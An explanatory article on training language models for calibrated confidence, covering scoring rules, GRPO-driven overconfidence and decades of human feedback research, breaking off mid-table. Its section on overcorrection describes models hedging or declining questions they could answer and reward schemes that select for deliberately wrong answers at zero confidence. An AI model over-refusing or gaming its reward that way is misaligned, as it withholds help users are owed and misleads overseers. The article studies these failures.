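# When Training a Model on Its Own Miscalibration Lowers Accuracy or Produces Blanket Hedging

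## Calibration training and three ways it can fail

Calibration training further trains a language model with feedback on how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model assigns 80% confidence to a thousand answers and about 800 are right, it is well calibrated at that level, and a user can use the number to decide whether to act on an answer, check it, or pass the question to a person. Models are more often overconfident than underconfident, so the feedback mostly lowers their confidence, sometimes too far. A model may then assign low confidence to everything, decline questions it would have answered correctly, or get fewer answers right than before the training. Psychologists have given people the same kind of feedback for much longer, and their results are a useful guide to how models may respond.

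### What a model's confidence is

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Every question ended by asking for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 100 meant complete certainty and 25 meant a random guess among the four options. The model produces this number as text, in the same way as its answer, so the number isn't guaranteed to reflect anything inside the model.

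Another way to measure a language model's confidence, which researchers often use, is to calculate the probability the model gives its answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This measure is less reliable when the model reasons in writing first. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once the reasoning has named option C as the answer, the token C is very likely to follow, whether or not C is right.

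Agreement between samples can be used to estimate a model's confidence without access to its probabilities. An evaluator asks the model the same question ten times and, if seven of the answers agree, takes 70% as the confidence in that answer. This requires generating ten answers instead of one.

These methods can give quite different results for the same model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, when asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answer is right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. Stated confidence can therefore be nearly useless even when the model has better information about whether it is right, which is one reason to think training could improve it.

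### How to score it

The example for all the measures is a model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is 60%. A declined question counts as not correct.

Suppose the model states 90% every time. Its bias, average confidence minus accuracy, is 0.90 − 0.60 = +0.30, or 30 points. A positive bias means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the bias, researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers by confidence, usually into ten groups, and find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here all 100 answers fall into one group, so the ECE is also 0.30. The result depends somewhat on where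 the borders between groups lie.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over all answers without grouping them. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, each right answer scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81. With 60% of the answers right, the average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

Now keep the same 60 right answers and change only the stated confidence:

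| Stated confidence | Bias | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 80% on one half (40 of 50 right), 40% on the other (20 of 50 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 30% every time | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

A model that gets 60% of its answers right and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. It lacks discrimination, the power of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose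 the model answers 100 questions, reporting 80% confidence on half and 40% on the other half, and is calibrated on both. Its 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 pairs and ties in 1,000, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400 = 0.71.

If a model states confidence q on questions where its true chance of being right is p, its expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term measures miscalibration. Stating 90% or 30% gives the same score when the true chance is 60%, because both miss by 0.30, which adds 0.09 to the second term's 0.24. The first term is zero when q equals p, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The second term shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so discrimination also improves the score. For example, splitting the questions into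 an 80% half and a 40% half lowers the average of p(1 − p) from 0.24 to 0.20.

The log score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so the penalty is 0.11 for a right answer at 90%, 2.30 for a wrong answer at 90%, and infinite for a wrong answer at 100%. Because confident errors are penalized so heavily, giving 90% every time gets a worse log score than giving 30% every time, although the two get the same Brier score.

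A good Brier score does not require much accuracy. On four-option questions, random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. In the results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% of the questions right but scored 0.213, which is worse than random guessing.

### How training for right answers inflates confidence

Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers token by token, including how sure they sound. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model instead tries problems without example answers to imitate, and an automatic check gives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this encourages guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same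 reward as a confident correct answer, and admitting ignorance gets 0, the same as an error.

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers, say eight, to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, regardless of the model's confidence. Training then makes the tokens of answers with positive values more likely and those of the others less likely.

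*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with separate rewards for answer and confidence. Before testing it, they trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with plain GRPO, and average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured overconfidence with positive calibration error, a variant of ECE that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with confidence taken from token probabilities.

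How bad this looks depends on the measure. Accuracy rose from 49% to 60% in the same run, and ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because the higher accuracy closed part of the gap with confidence. When the researchers instead asked the model to state its confidence as a number, the positive calibration error also fell, from 0.426 to 0.363. The reported values must use a different weighting from the printed formula, which makes the positive error a part of ECE that could never exceed it, so they are safest to read only as showing the direction of change. Discrimination worsened with both methods. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence, which is barely better than chance.

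In a cleaner case, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model, with RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards the model got 63% right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. ECE on HotpotQA had still fallen from 0.53, because accuracy had risen from 40%. Calibration worsened on six other sets of questions, where the model became more confident but barely more accurate. Accuracy there went from 53.3% to 53.9%, while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The average probability the trained model gave to an answer's tokens still helped separate right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72.

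Ma and colleagues argue that expected accuracy is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single right answer, so nothing in the reward for correctness stops the probabilities from sharpening. Expected accuracy is equally high when the model spreads its probability over several right answers, or over several ways of writing the same one. RLVR therefore permits the collapse but does not require it, and the evidence that it happens in practice has to come from experiments.

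GRPO can also make a model overconfident, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of chance events and rewarded them with the log score. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. GRPO produced an ECE of 0.29. Two other algorithms and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation produced 0.04 or less, with nearly the same accuracy.

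If an event has a true probability of 70%, a group might contain two predictions from the model, 70% and 90%. When the event happens, 90% gets a slightly better log score (−0.11 against −0.36). When it does not, 90% gets a much worse one (−2.30 against −1.20). The 70% prediction scores better on average, because the rare large loss from predicting 90% outweighs the frequent small gain. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this difference in size. The better prediction always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so 90% gets the higher reward seven times out of ten. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO drove predictions to the extremes the set-up allowed, 1% and 99%. This mechanism cannot explain the Qwen3-8B run, where the reward was correctness, but it matters to anyone who uses GRPO to train confidence itself.

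### How overconfident current models are

In 2026 measurements, calibration varied widely between models, and between tasks for the same model. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, had models judge whether texts contained invented or contradictory claims, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 16 points. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on financial documents. Its stated confidence was about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. The study has only 41 questions, and its automatic grader marked some right answers as wrong, so the true gap is probably smaller. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found almost no bias when GPT-5.6 Sol attributed answers to writers of different ages, with stated confidence of 64% and accuracy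 of 63%.

Some leading models are underconfident instead. In the age test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated 67% confidence and was right 94% of the time. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name who wrote a text. On recent public texts, Claude Fable 5.2 stated 17% confidence on average and was right for 27%, while the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% and was right for 5%. Command-line agents look more uniformly overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted whether they would complete a task before starting it. All of them overestimated their success, by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

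Question difficulty explains part of this. In a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One test asked for a person's age at death, given their sex and an age they had already reached. When the guess had to fall within one year of the truth, models stated 34% confidence, but the true chance of being right was 10%. Widening the range to twenty years raised their stated confidence to 80% and the true chance to 92%. Confidence changed with difficulty, but not enough, a pattern long known in people as the hard-easy effect. Benchmarks that select for hard questions will therefore make models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use. For example, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) admitted only questions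 that several leading models had answered incorrectly, and its first results showed accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%.

In calibration training, feedback that simply lowered confidence would help GPT-6 Sol as a judge of hallucinations but would make Claude Fable 5.2 worse at stating how likely it is to have named the right author.

### Overcorrection, blanket hedging and lower accuracy

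Return to the model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and states 90% every time, and suppose that calibration training goes wrong.

Overcorrection turns a model's overconfidence into underconfidence. If a model that is right 60% of the time goes from always stating 90% to always stating 30%, its ECE and Brier score don't change, so a paper that reported only those two metrics would miss the shift. Detecting it requires checking whether stated confidence is above or below accuracy. Overcorrection doesn't necessarily damage discrimination. Suppose the model states 50% on the half of the questions where its accuracy is 80%, and 10% on the half where its accuracy is 40%. It is 30 points too low on both halves, but its AUROC is still 0.71, and adding 30 points to every stated confidence fully corrects its calibration.

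Blanket hedging means lowering confidence, or declining to answer, across the board without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A mild case is going from 90% confidence on every answer to 60% on every answer. ECE drops from 0.30 to 0, and the Brier score improves too. Only AUROC, which stays at 0.50, shows that a user still cannot tell which 40 answers are wrong, and no fixed adjustment to the confidence numbers will help.

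Hedging by abstaining, for example by answering "I don't know", does more harm. If the model declines 50 of the 100 questions at random, it gets 30 of the other 50 right. Its accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 60% to 30%, and it is still wrong on 40% of the questions it answers. If it instead declined the half it does worse on, it would get 40 of the other 50 right. Even this better policy involves some over-refusal, which is abstaining on questions the model would have answered correctly. It does this on 20 questions, compared with 30 when it declines at random.

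Lower accuracy can have quite different causes. One is that training may destroy skill, so that the model no longer finds answers it used to find. This may have happened when Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics using reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration. Before that stage, they briefly fine-tuned the model on 500 supervised examples containing written analyses of uncertainty. The resulting model had the best calibration of all on unfamiliar tasks, but its accuracy on them dropped significantly, and they suspect that the fine-tuning had overwritten earlier abilities. The remedy for lost skill is gentler training or more varied examples.

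A model can also keep its skill but withhold answers. When the model declines the half of the questions it is weaker on, its accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, though it could still produce all 60 right answers. Lowering the reward for abstaining, or prompting for a best guess, brings the answers back.

The reward can favour wrong answers. If a model is rewarded only for its Brier score, it can get a perfect score of 0 by answering every question with something certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Its accuracy is then 0%. The model gives these answers on purpose only in the sense that training selects for them. Better examples will not fix this, because the fault is in the reward. Adding a reward for correctness helps with some scoring rules but may fail with others, such as the log score.

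Requiring the model to answer every question is a quick test of why accuracy fell. Accuracy recovers if the model was withholding correct answers, but not if it has lost the ability to produce them or if the reward has trained it to answer wrongly. In the last case, the wrong answers come with a stated confidence near 0, which loss of ability alone would give no particular reason to expect.

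## The 1996 review that found feedback often lowers performance

Since the early 1900s, psychologists have tested whether telling people how well they are doing at a task improves their performance. Feedback on confidence is a special case of this. Feedback usually helps, but it often does harm. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), the management researchers Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 607 comparisons between people who got feedback and people who did not, and found that feedback had lowered performance in more than a third of them.

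Few psychologists expected feedback to lower performance. Edward Thorndike had argued in 1913 that positive feedback acts as a reward and negative feedback as a punishment, so both should improve performance. In an influential 1956 review of fifty years of research, Ammons concluded that feedback increases learning and motivation. In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), a short restatement of their work, Kluger and DeNisi show how selective that review was. Ammons reported that a mechanical device for marking multiple-choice answers immediately helped students learn in most cases, but ignored its inventor's finding that students learned less Russian vocabulary with it. Ammons also took people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance.

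### The studies and the average effect

Kluger and DeNisi started with about 2,500 papers and 500 technical reports. They kept only studies that compared a group that got feedback with a control group that differed only in getting none. For example, they dropped studies that gave one group both feedback and a goal and the other group neither, because either could have caused the result. Studies also had to measure performance, include at least ten participants and report enough detail to calculate an effect. Only 131 reports met these criteria. They covered 12,652 people and 23,663 observations, since many participants contributed more than one.

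The researchers put the results on one scale using Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of people with and without feedback, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average d was 0.41. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of about 4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with feedback does better than about 66% of people without it.

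About 38% of the effects were negative. Each effect compares two groups, so this does not mean that feedback made 38% of people worse. Each report supplied between four and five effects on average, so the 607 effects are not all independent, and a laboratory that ran many versions of one harmful set-up would have pushed the percentage up.

Small groups differ by chance, so some negative results would appear even if feedback always helped by the same amount. Kluger and DeNisi estimated that sampling error would give the effects a variance of about 0.09. With that variance, roughly 9% of the results would fall below zero if the true effect were 0.41 everywhere. The actual variance was 0.97, and the excess has to come from differences between the studies in the feedback, the task or the quality of the experiment.

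Feedback reporting success and feedback reporting failure had about the same average effect on performance. In their 1998 paper, Kluger and DeNisi suggest that people respond to feedback in two ways at once. A large gap between result and target, in either direction, raises arousal and makes people think more about the task. A result above the target also feels more pleasant than one below it and sets off more thoughts about other things. These reactions can help or hurt performance depending on the work, so whether the feedback reports success or failure predicts little by itself. They offered this as a first explanation that still needed testing.

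### Four ways to close a gap

Their broader explanation, feedback intervention theory, builds on control theory, which treats behaviour as a continual comparison between how things are and some standard. Take a student who aims for 80% on a practice exam and scores 60%. The feedback reveals a gap of 20 points, and the student can respond to it in four ways:

- try harder, or try a different method, to reach 80% next time
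- lower the standard and settle for 60%
- reject the feedback, for example by deciding that the exam was unfair
- give up the task and drop the course

Only the first is likely to raise the next score. A score above the standard also creates a gap. A student who aimed for 80% and got 95% may aim higher, but may also relax and study less, which is one way positive feedback can lower performance.

An overconfident person can close the gap between their confidence and their accuracy by learning more or by stating lower confidence every time. The second option, a shortcut that exam scores don't allow, is far easier and amounts to blanket hedging.

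A language model in training has fewer ways to respond to feedback than a person. It cannot dismiss the feedback or quit, because the algorithm adjusts it after each batch of answers whether or not the feedback is fair. It also cannot change the standard, which the developer sets. But it can still close the gap by changing its stated confidence, and nothing in the theory suggests that feedback on the gap alone would favour the harder way of closing it.

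The theory's other main idea is that people have many standards but limited attention, and only the gaps they attend to affect what they do. Kluger and DeNisi arrange the standards in three levels. The lowest level covers the details of the task, such as which formula to use. The middle level covers motivation for the task as a whole, such as whether the work is good enough and whether it needs more effort. The top level covers the self, including whether one is clever or looks competent to others. People normally attend to the middle level, and feedback can move their attention up or down.

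At the middle level, a gap usually leads to more effort. If effort doesn't close it, attention may drop to the details, and the person starts trying other methods. This works when the feedback has enough information to tell a good method from a bad one. Without it, people may keep switching methods and become less consistent.

Attention to the self carries more risk because it takes thought away from the task and brings emotions that can interfere with the work. On simple tasks it may be harmless or even help, much as people often do easy things faster in front of an audience. The 1998 paper describes an unpublished master's thesis in which participants picked the odd one out of three lights and then moved a finger to it. With an experimenter sitting next to them, they moved faster but took slightly longer to choose. The delay was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that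 attention to the self can speed up one part of a task while slowing another.

### Which feedback and tasks went with harm

To test the theory, Kluger and DeNisi sorted the effects by features of the feedback, the task and the situation. The table gives the average d for some of these comparisons, with the number of effects in brackets. Each comparison uses only part of the 607 effects, so the averages do not combine to give 0.41.

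| Feature | Average d with it | Average d without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback designed to discourage | −0.14 (49) | 0.33 (388) |
| Praise | 0.09 (80) | 0.34 (358) |
| High threat to self-esteem (against low) | 0.08 (102) | 0.47 (170) |
| Very complex task (against simple) | 0.03 (107) | 0.55 (114) |
| Feedback from a computer | 0.41 (87) | 0.23 (337) |
| Feedback includes the correct solution | 0.43 (114) | 0.25 (197) |
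| Feedback shows change since earlier attempts | 0.55 (50) | 0.28 (380) |
| Goal-setting alongside the feedback | 0.51 (37) | 0.30 (373) |

Only discouraging feedback lowered performance on average. But the average effect on very complex tasks was near zero, so if results on those tasks varied as widely as results overall, nearly half of them were negative.

Most of the pattern fits the theory. Praise and discouragement both turn people's attention to themselves, and feedback that included either did worse than feedback without it. Showing the correct solution directs attention to the task, and feedback from a computer gives people less reason to worry about what someone thinks of them. Kluger and DeNisi point out that the result for complex tasks means the people who probably need feedback most benefit from it least.

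However, these comparisons are between studies, and no one assigned the features at random. Features also tend to occur together. For instance, discouraging feedback probably threatens self-esteem too, so the two rows may partly reflect the same experiments. The researchers also could not say which properties of tennis and of managing employees make feedback work differently for each. They called the theory preliminary and described the role of the task as "still poorly understood". They advised combining feedback with clear goals and, above all, testing whether it works before relying on it.

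### What later reviews changed

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), the broadest later check, found less harm. It pooled 994 effects from 435 studies of feedback in education, with more than 61,000 participants. The average d was 0.55, which fell to 0.48 after 35 extreme values were removed. Some of these were implausibly large, including one of almost 12 standard deviations listed in an earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward for learning. Of the 994 effects, 17% were negative, less than half the share in the 1996 review.

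Part of the difference may come from looser rules for including studies. About a quarter of the effects came from studies that tested the same people before and after feedback, without a control group. People often improve with practice alone, and these studies can't separate that improvement from the effect of feedback. Their average d was 0.63. The average for controlled studies was 0.42, almost exactly Kluger and DeNisi's figure. But this cannot explain the whole difference in the share of negative effects. Even if every negative effect had come from a controlled study, only about a quarter of the controlled results would have been negative. The restriction to education may also matter, since Kluger and DeNisi included experiments from other settings too.

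Missing studies probably make the results look better than they are. Effects averaged 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations, and only the journal articles showed the lopsided pattern that appears when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. The newer review is also not a fully independent check, because Wisniewski and colleagues took their studies from 32 earlier meta-analyses, including the educational part of Kluger and DeNisi's data, and half of the effects dated from 1985 or before.

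The effects of feedback varied widely in both reviews. In the 2020 review, sampling error could not explain about 83% of the variation between effects, even after extreme values were removed. The amount of information in the feedback explained some of it. Rewards and punishments, which contain little information, had an average d of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which typically marks an answer right or wrong and gives the correct one, averaged 0.46. High-information feedback, which also helps learners monitor their own work, averaged 0.99. The researchers think it succeeds because students learn why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time. The 0.99 average comes from only 42 effects, which vary a great deal, so its exact size means little. The order of the three types is more informative, and it fits the 1996 finding that feedback works better when it includes the correct solution.

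By this standard, telling people they were overconfident by 15 points is poor feedback, because they don't learn which answers they should have been less confident in.

Few of the studies in either review measured confidence, so we can't tell from them how often feedback makes people underconfident. The closest measure in the 2020 review is a group of motivational outcomes that includes self-efficacy (a person's belief in their own ability) and persistence. Feedback had a smaller average effect on these outcomes (d = 0.33), and 21% of the effects were negative. Rewards or punishments without further information produced 86% of those negative effects. Psychologists have studied feedback aimed at confidence in separate, mostly smaller experiments.

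More recent work addresses other questions. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025), for example, is a meta-analysis of studies comparing AI feedback with human feedback. The difference in performance was small and not statistically significant (g = 0.25, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60, where g is a version of d corrected for small samples). The abstract concludes that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback, but the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable difference. Because both groups received feedback, the comparison doesn't show how often either kind does worse than no feedback, so the 1996 estimate of harm still rests mainly on old experiments.

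### Chasing chance results

Feedback that is accurate and has nothing to do with self-esteem can also mislead people when chance plays a large part in the outcome. Psychologists have studied this with cue-learning tasks, in which a person predicts a value from several clues, none fully reliable, over many trials. After each prediction, the person may be shown the true value, which is called outcome feedback.

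*Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarizes an early experiment in which 72 students estimated a number on the back of a card from the size of a circle on the front, the position of a line across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. One group saw the correct number after each card. A second group could instead compare how much they had relied on each clue with how useful the clue was, and a third group got both kinds of feedback. The comparison helped more than the correct numbers did, and students who got both did no better than those who got the comparison alone.

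*Negative Effects of Outcome-Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, a 1973 paper by Kenneth Hammond, David Summers and Donald Deane, reported that people who already knew how the clues worked made worse predictions if they also saw the outcome of every trial. Even the best rule is often wrong in such a task. People probably took each miss as a reason to change the rule, and so applied a good rule inconsistently.

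People can still learn a lot from noisy outcomes. In another experiment in Holzworth's bibliography, 57 participants made 200 predictions from three clues. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.73 with the true values, compared with 0.83 for the best possible rule. They also ranked the clues correctly, weighting them 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, compared with ideal weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Part of the remaining loss came from inconsistency. Predictions made with one fixed rule would correlate perfectly with that rule, but for these participants the correlation was about 0.90.

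In tasks where clues and outcomes are categories rather than quantities, adding information about the clues to outcome feedback had often failed to improve predictions and sometimes made them worse. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports three later experiments, which found that this information can help if it lets people see which outcome each clue predicts. As in the reviews of education, people benefited from information they could use to correct the rule.

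How often people see results matters too. In *Is timely information always better?* (2009), Lurie and Swaminathan ran four experiments in which participants managed a shop's stock. *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the first, in which 76 students ordered a perishable product over two games of 30 days each. Some ordered every day, others every three or six days, and they could not carry unsold stock over to the next period. After each period, they saw each day's demand and their profit.

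Demand varied at random within a fixed range, so one day's sales did not help predict the next day's. A student who had worked out a good order should have repeated it. Yet students who ordered daily made lower profits than the others, especially when demand varied widely, and they appeared to give too much weight to the previous day's results. The other students saw the same daily figures in batches, so a lack of information does not explain the daily group's lower profits. But the daily group also placed more orders, which gave it more opportunities to make a bad change. The first game therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing results often from the effect of acting on them often.

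A field experiment in a workplace found a similar but milder effect. Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez (2016) varied the frequency and detail of feedback given to 800 professionals who worked for an insurance repair company. Detailed monthly feedback gave the best results. Weekly feedback, detailed or not, neither raised nor lowered performance compared with a control group that got monthly summaries. Noise may not be the only cause. In *The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance*, Lam, DeRue and colleagues (2011) found that performance rose with more frequent feedback up to a point and then fell, as people put less effort into the task.

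Calibration feedback is especially noisy because a single answer is either right or wrong, so a stated confidence of 70% can never match it. Suppose a person states 70% on ten questions and has a 70% chance of getting each one right. In about 15% of such sets, they will get five or fewer right and seem overconfident by at least 20 points. In another 15%, they will get nine or ten right and seem underconfident by at least 20 points. A perfectly calibrated person who adjusts after every ten questions will therefore often seem to have good reason to change, but any change will make their calibration worse. Over 100 questions, an error of 20 points almost never happens.

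Developers can protect a model from most of this noise by averaging over many answers and adjusting it in small steps. But averaging does not remove a systematic error in the training signal, such as the one GRPO introduced in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. More data of the same kind would only have reinforced the overconfidence.

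## Laboratory experiments that gave people feedback on their confidence

Probably the most intensive attempt to train people's confidence took place in Oregon in the late 1970s. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. For each question, they chose one of two answers and stated the probability that it was right. After each session they got a report with their Brier score, their overconfidence and a graph of how often they had been right at each level of confidence. An experimenter then discussed it with them for five to ten minutes.

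Calibration clearly improved, almost entirely after the first report. The other ten sessions added little. In a second experiment with only three sessions, the researchers found the same pattern. Stone and Opel (2000), reviewing this work in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, point out that discrimination did not improve.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suggest that people learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they stated. Someone who finds that only 75% of their "90%" answers were right can say 75% the next time they feel that sure. One report is enough to learn this, which is consistent with how quickly people changed. The adjustment also explains why discrimination stayed the same, because it lowers confidence in right and wrong answers together.

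However, a simple adjustment should carry over easily to other tasks, and it mostly didn't. The training helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people's trouble turning a feeling of doubt into a number could not fully explain overconfidence. The samples were also small. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, object that the participants were just 12 acquaintances of the experimenters, although the two experiments together trained 24 people. About a third of them already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

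### Overcorrection and the hard-easy effect

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) followed up in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* by giving a 500-question test to 15 of the people they had trained, between three months and a year after the training. The questions asked, for example, which of two cities had more inhabitants or which of two events happened first. Some of the 15 had already seen all of the questions during the training, but no one had told them the answers. Twelve untrained people and eight experts, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, took the same test. All eight experts had read the research on overconfidence.

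| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Bias, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Number who were underconfident | 1 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 8 of 8 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The experts were about as badly calibrated as the untrained group, but they were underconfident where the untrained group was overconfident. No one had given them feedback on their own answers, so they were reacting to what they knew about people in general. Nobody had measured their calibration before they took up the subject, but in an earlier study, 19 employees of a similar research institute who knew nothing about calibration were severely overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff think the experts were so determined not to be overconfident that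 they overcorrected.

The trained group had the best calibration of the three, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that this showed any skill. They pointed to the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They had split the test into an easier half, where people got 81% right, and a harder half, where they got 58% right. Even in the untrained group, 10 of the 12 people were underconfident on the easier half.

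The last row of the table measures the cause by dividing the rise in a person's average confidence from the harder half to the easier half by the rise in their accuracy. A person who adjusted fully to difficulty would score 1. At 0.30, confidence rises only 7 points when accuracy rises 24, so the two can match at only one level of difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that they would match at 78% accuracy for the untrained group, 63% for the trained group and 58% for the experts.

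The trained group scored 67% both in their last training session and on this test, so they may have looked well calibrated only because the test happened to be about as hard as their training sessions. On a test where everyone got 80% right, the untrained group would probably have been better calibrated. The training had lowered people's confidence without making them more sensitive to difficulty. The difference between 0.37 and 0.30 was not statistically significant.

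Part of the hard-easy effect can be an artefact of how researchers define difficulty. If they call a question easy because many participants got it right, some questions will count as easy only because participants made lucky guesses, which raise accuracy without raising confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this by defining difficulty in advance. They took the two numbers compared in each question, such as the populations of two cities, divided the larger by the smaller, and treated questions with a larger ratio as easier. They still found the effect.

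This makes an improvement in calibration hard to interpret when the task's difficulty has also changed. In a 1977 experiment that Stone and Opel describe, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to tell European from American handwriting. Those who had studied samples got 71% right, compared with 51% for those who had not, and they were also better calibrated. But people are usually close to calibrated when they get between 70% and 80% right. Studying the samples had made the task easier, and that alone could explain the better calibration.

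### Feedback on confidence compared with lessons in the subject

Stone and Opel designed their experiment to separate these explanations. They recruited 84 psychology students who knew little about art and showed them slides, mostly of paintings and sculptures, from four periods: Classical, Medieval, Renaissance and Impressionist. For each slide, the students saw the names of two periods and stated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the work came from the later one. They judged 100 slides before the training and another 100 after it, at five a minute. Half of the slides in each set were easy and half were hard, based on how well 50 other students had done on them. If lessons reduced overconfidence only by making the task easier, they should reduce it on the hard slides but make students underconfident on the easy ones.

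Everyone began with a short explanation of calibration and the promise of $20 for each of the three most accurate students. The students then split into three groups for 45 minutes:

- Twenty-nine students got performance feedback. Each saw a graph of their own calibration, and an experimenter spent two to five minutes explaining it and suggesting improvements, above all to avoid extreme probabilities that they could not justify. They kept the graph for the second test.
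- Thirty students attended a half-hour lecture on art history. They got a handout listing five to ten features of each period, took notes on it and practised on 20 of the slides they had already seen. They could also use their notes in the second test.
- Twenty-five students, the control group, did an unrelated task.

The table shows the averages before and after. To calculate bias and accuracy, Stone and Opel converted each judgement into an answer and a level of confidence in that answer, so a 20% chance of the later period became 80% confidence in the earlier one.

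| | Performance feedback | Art lecture | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: bias, in points | +18.8 → +10.6 | +17.6 → +18.4 | +18.8 → +16.8 |
| Hard slides: accuracy | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: discrimination index | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Easy slides: bias, in points | +4.2 → −2.2 | +4.1 → +11.2 | +4.9 → +2.3 |
| Easy slides: accuracy | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
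| Easy slides: discrimination index | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

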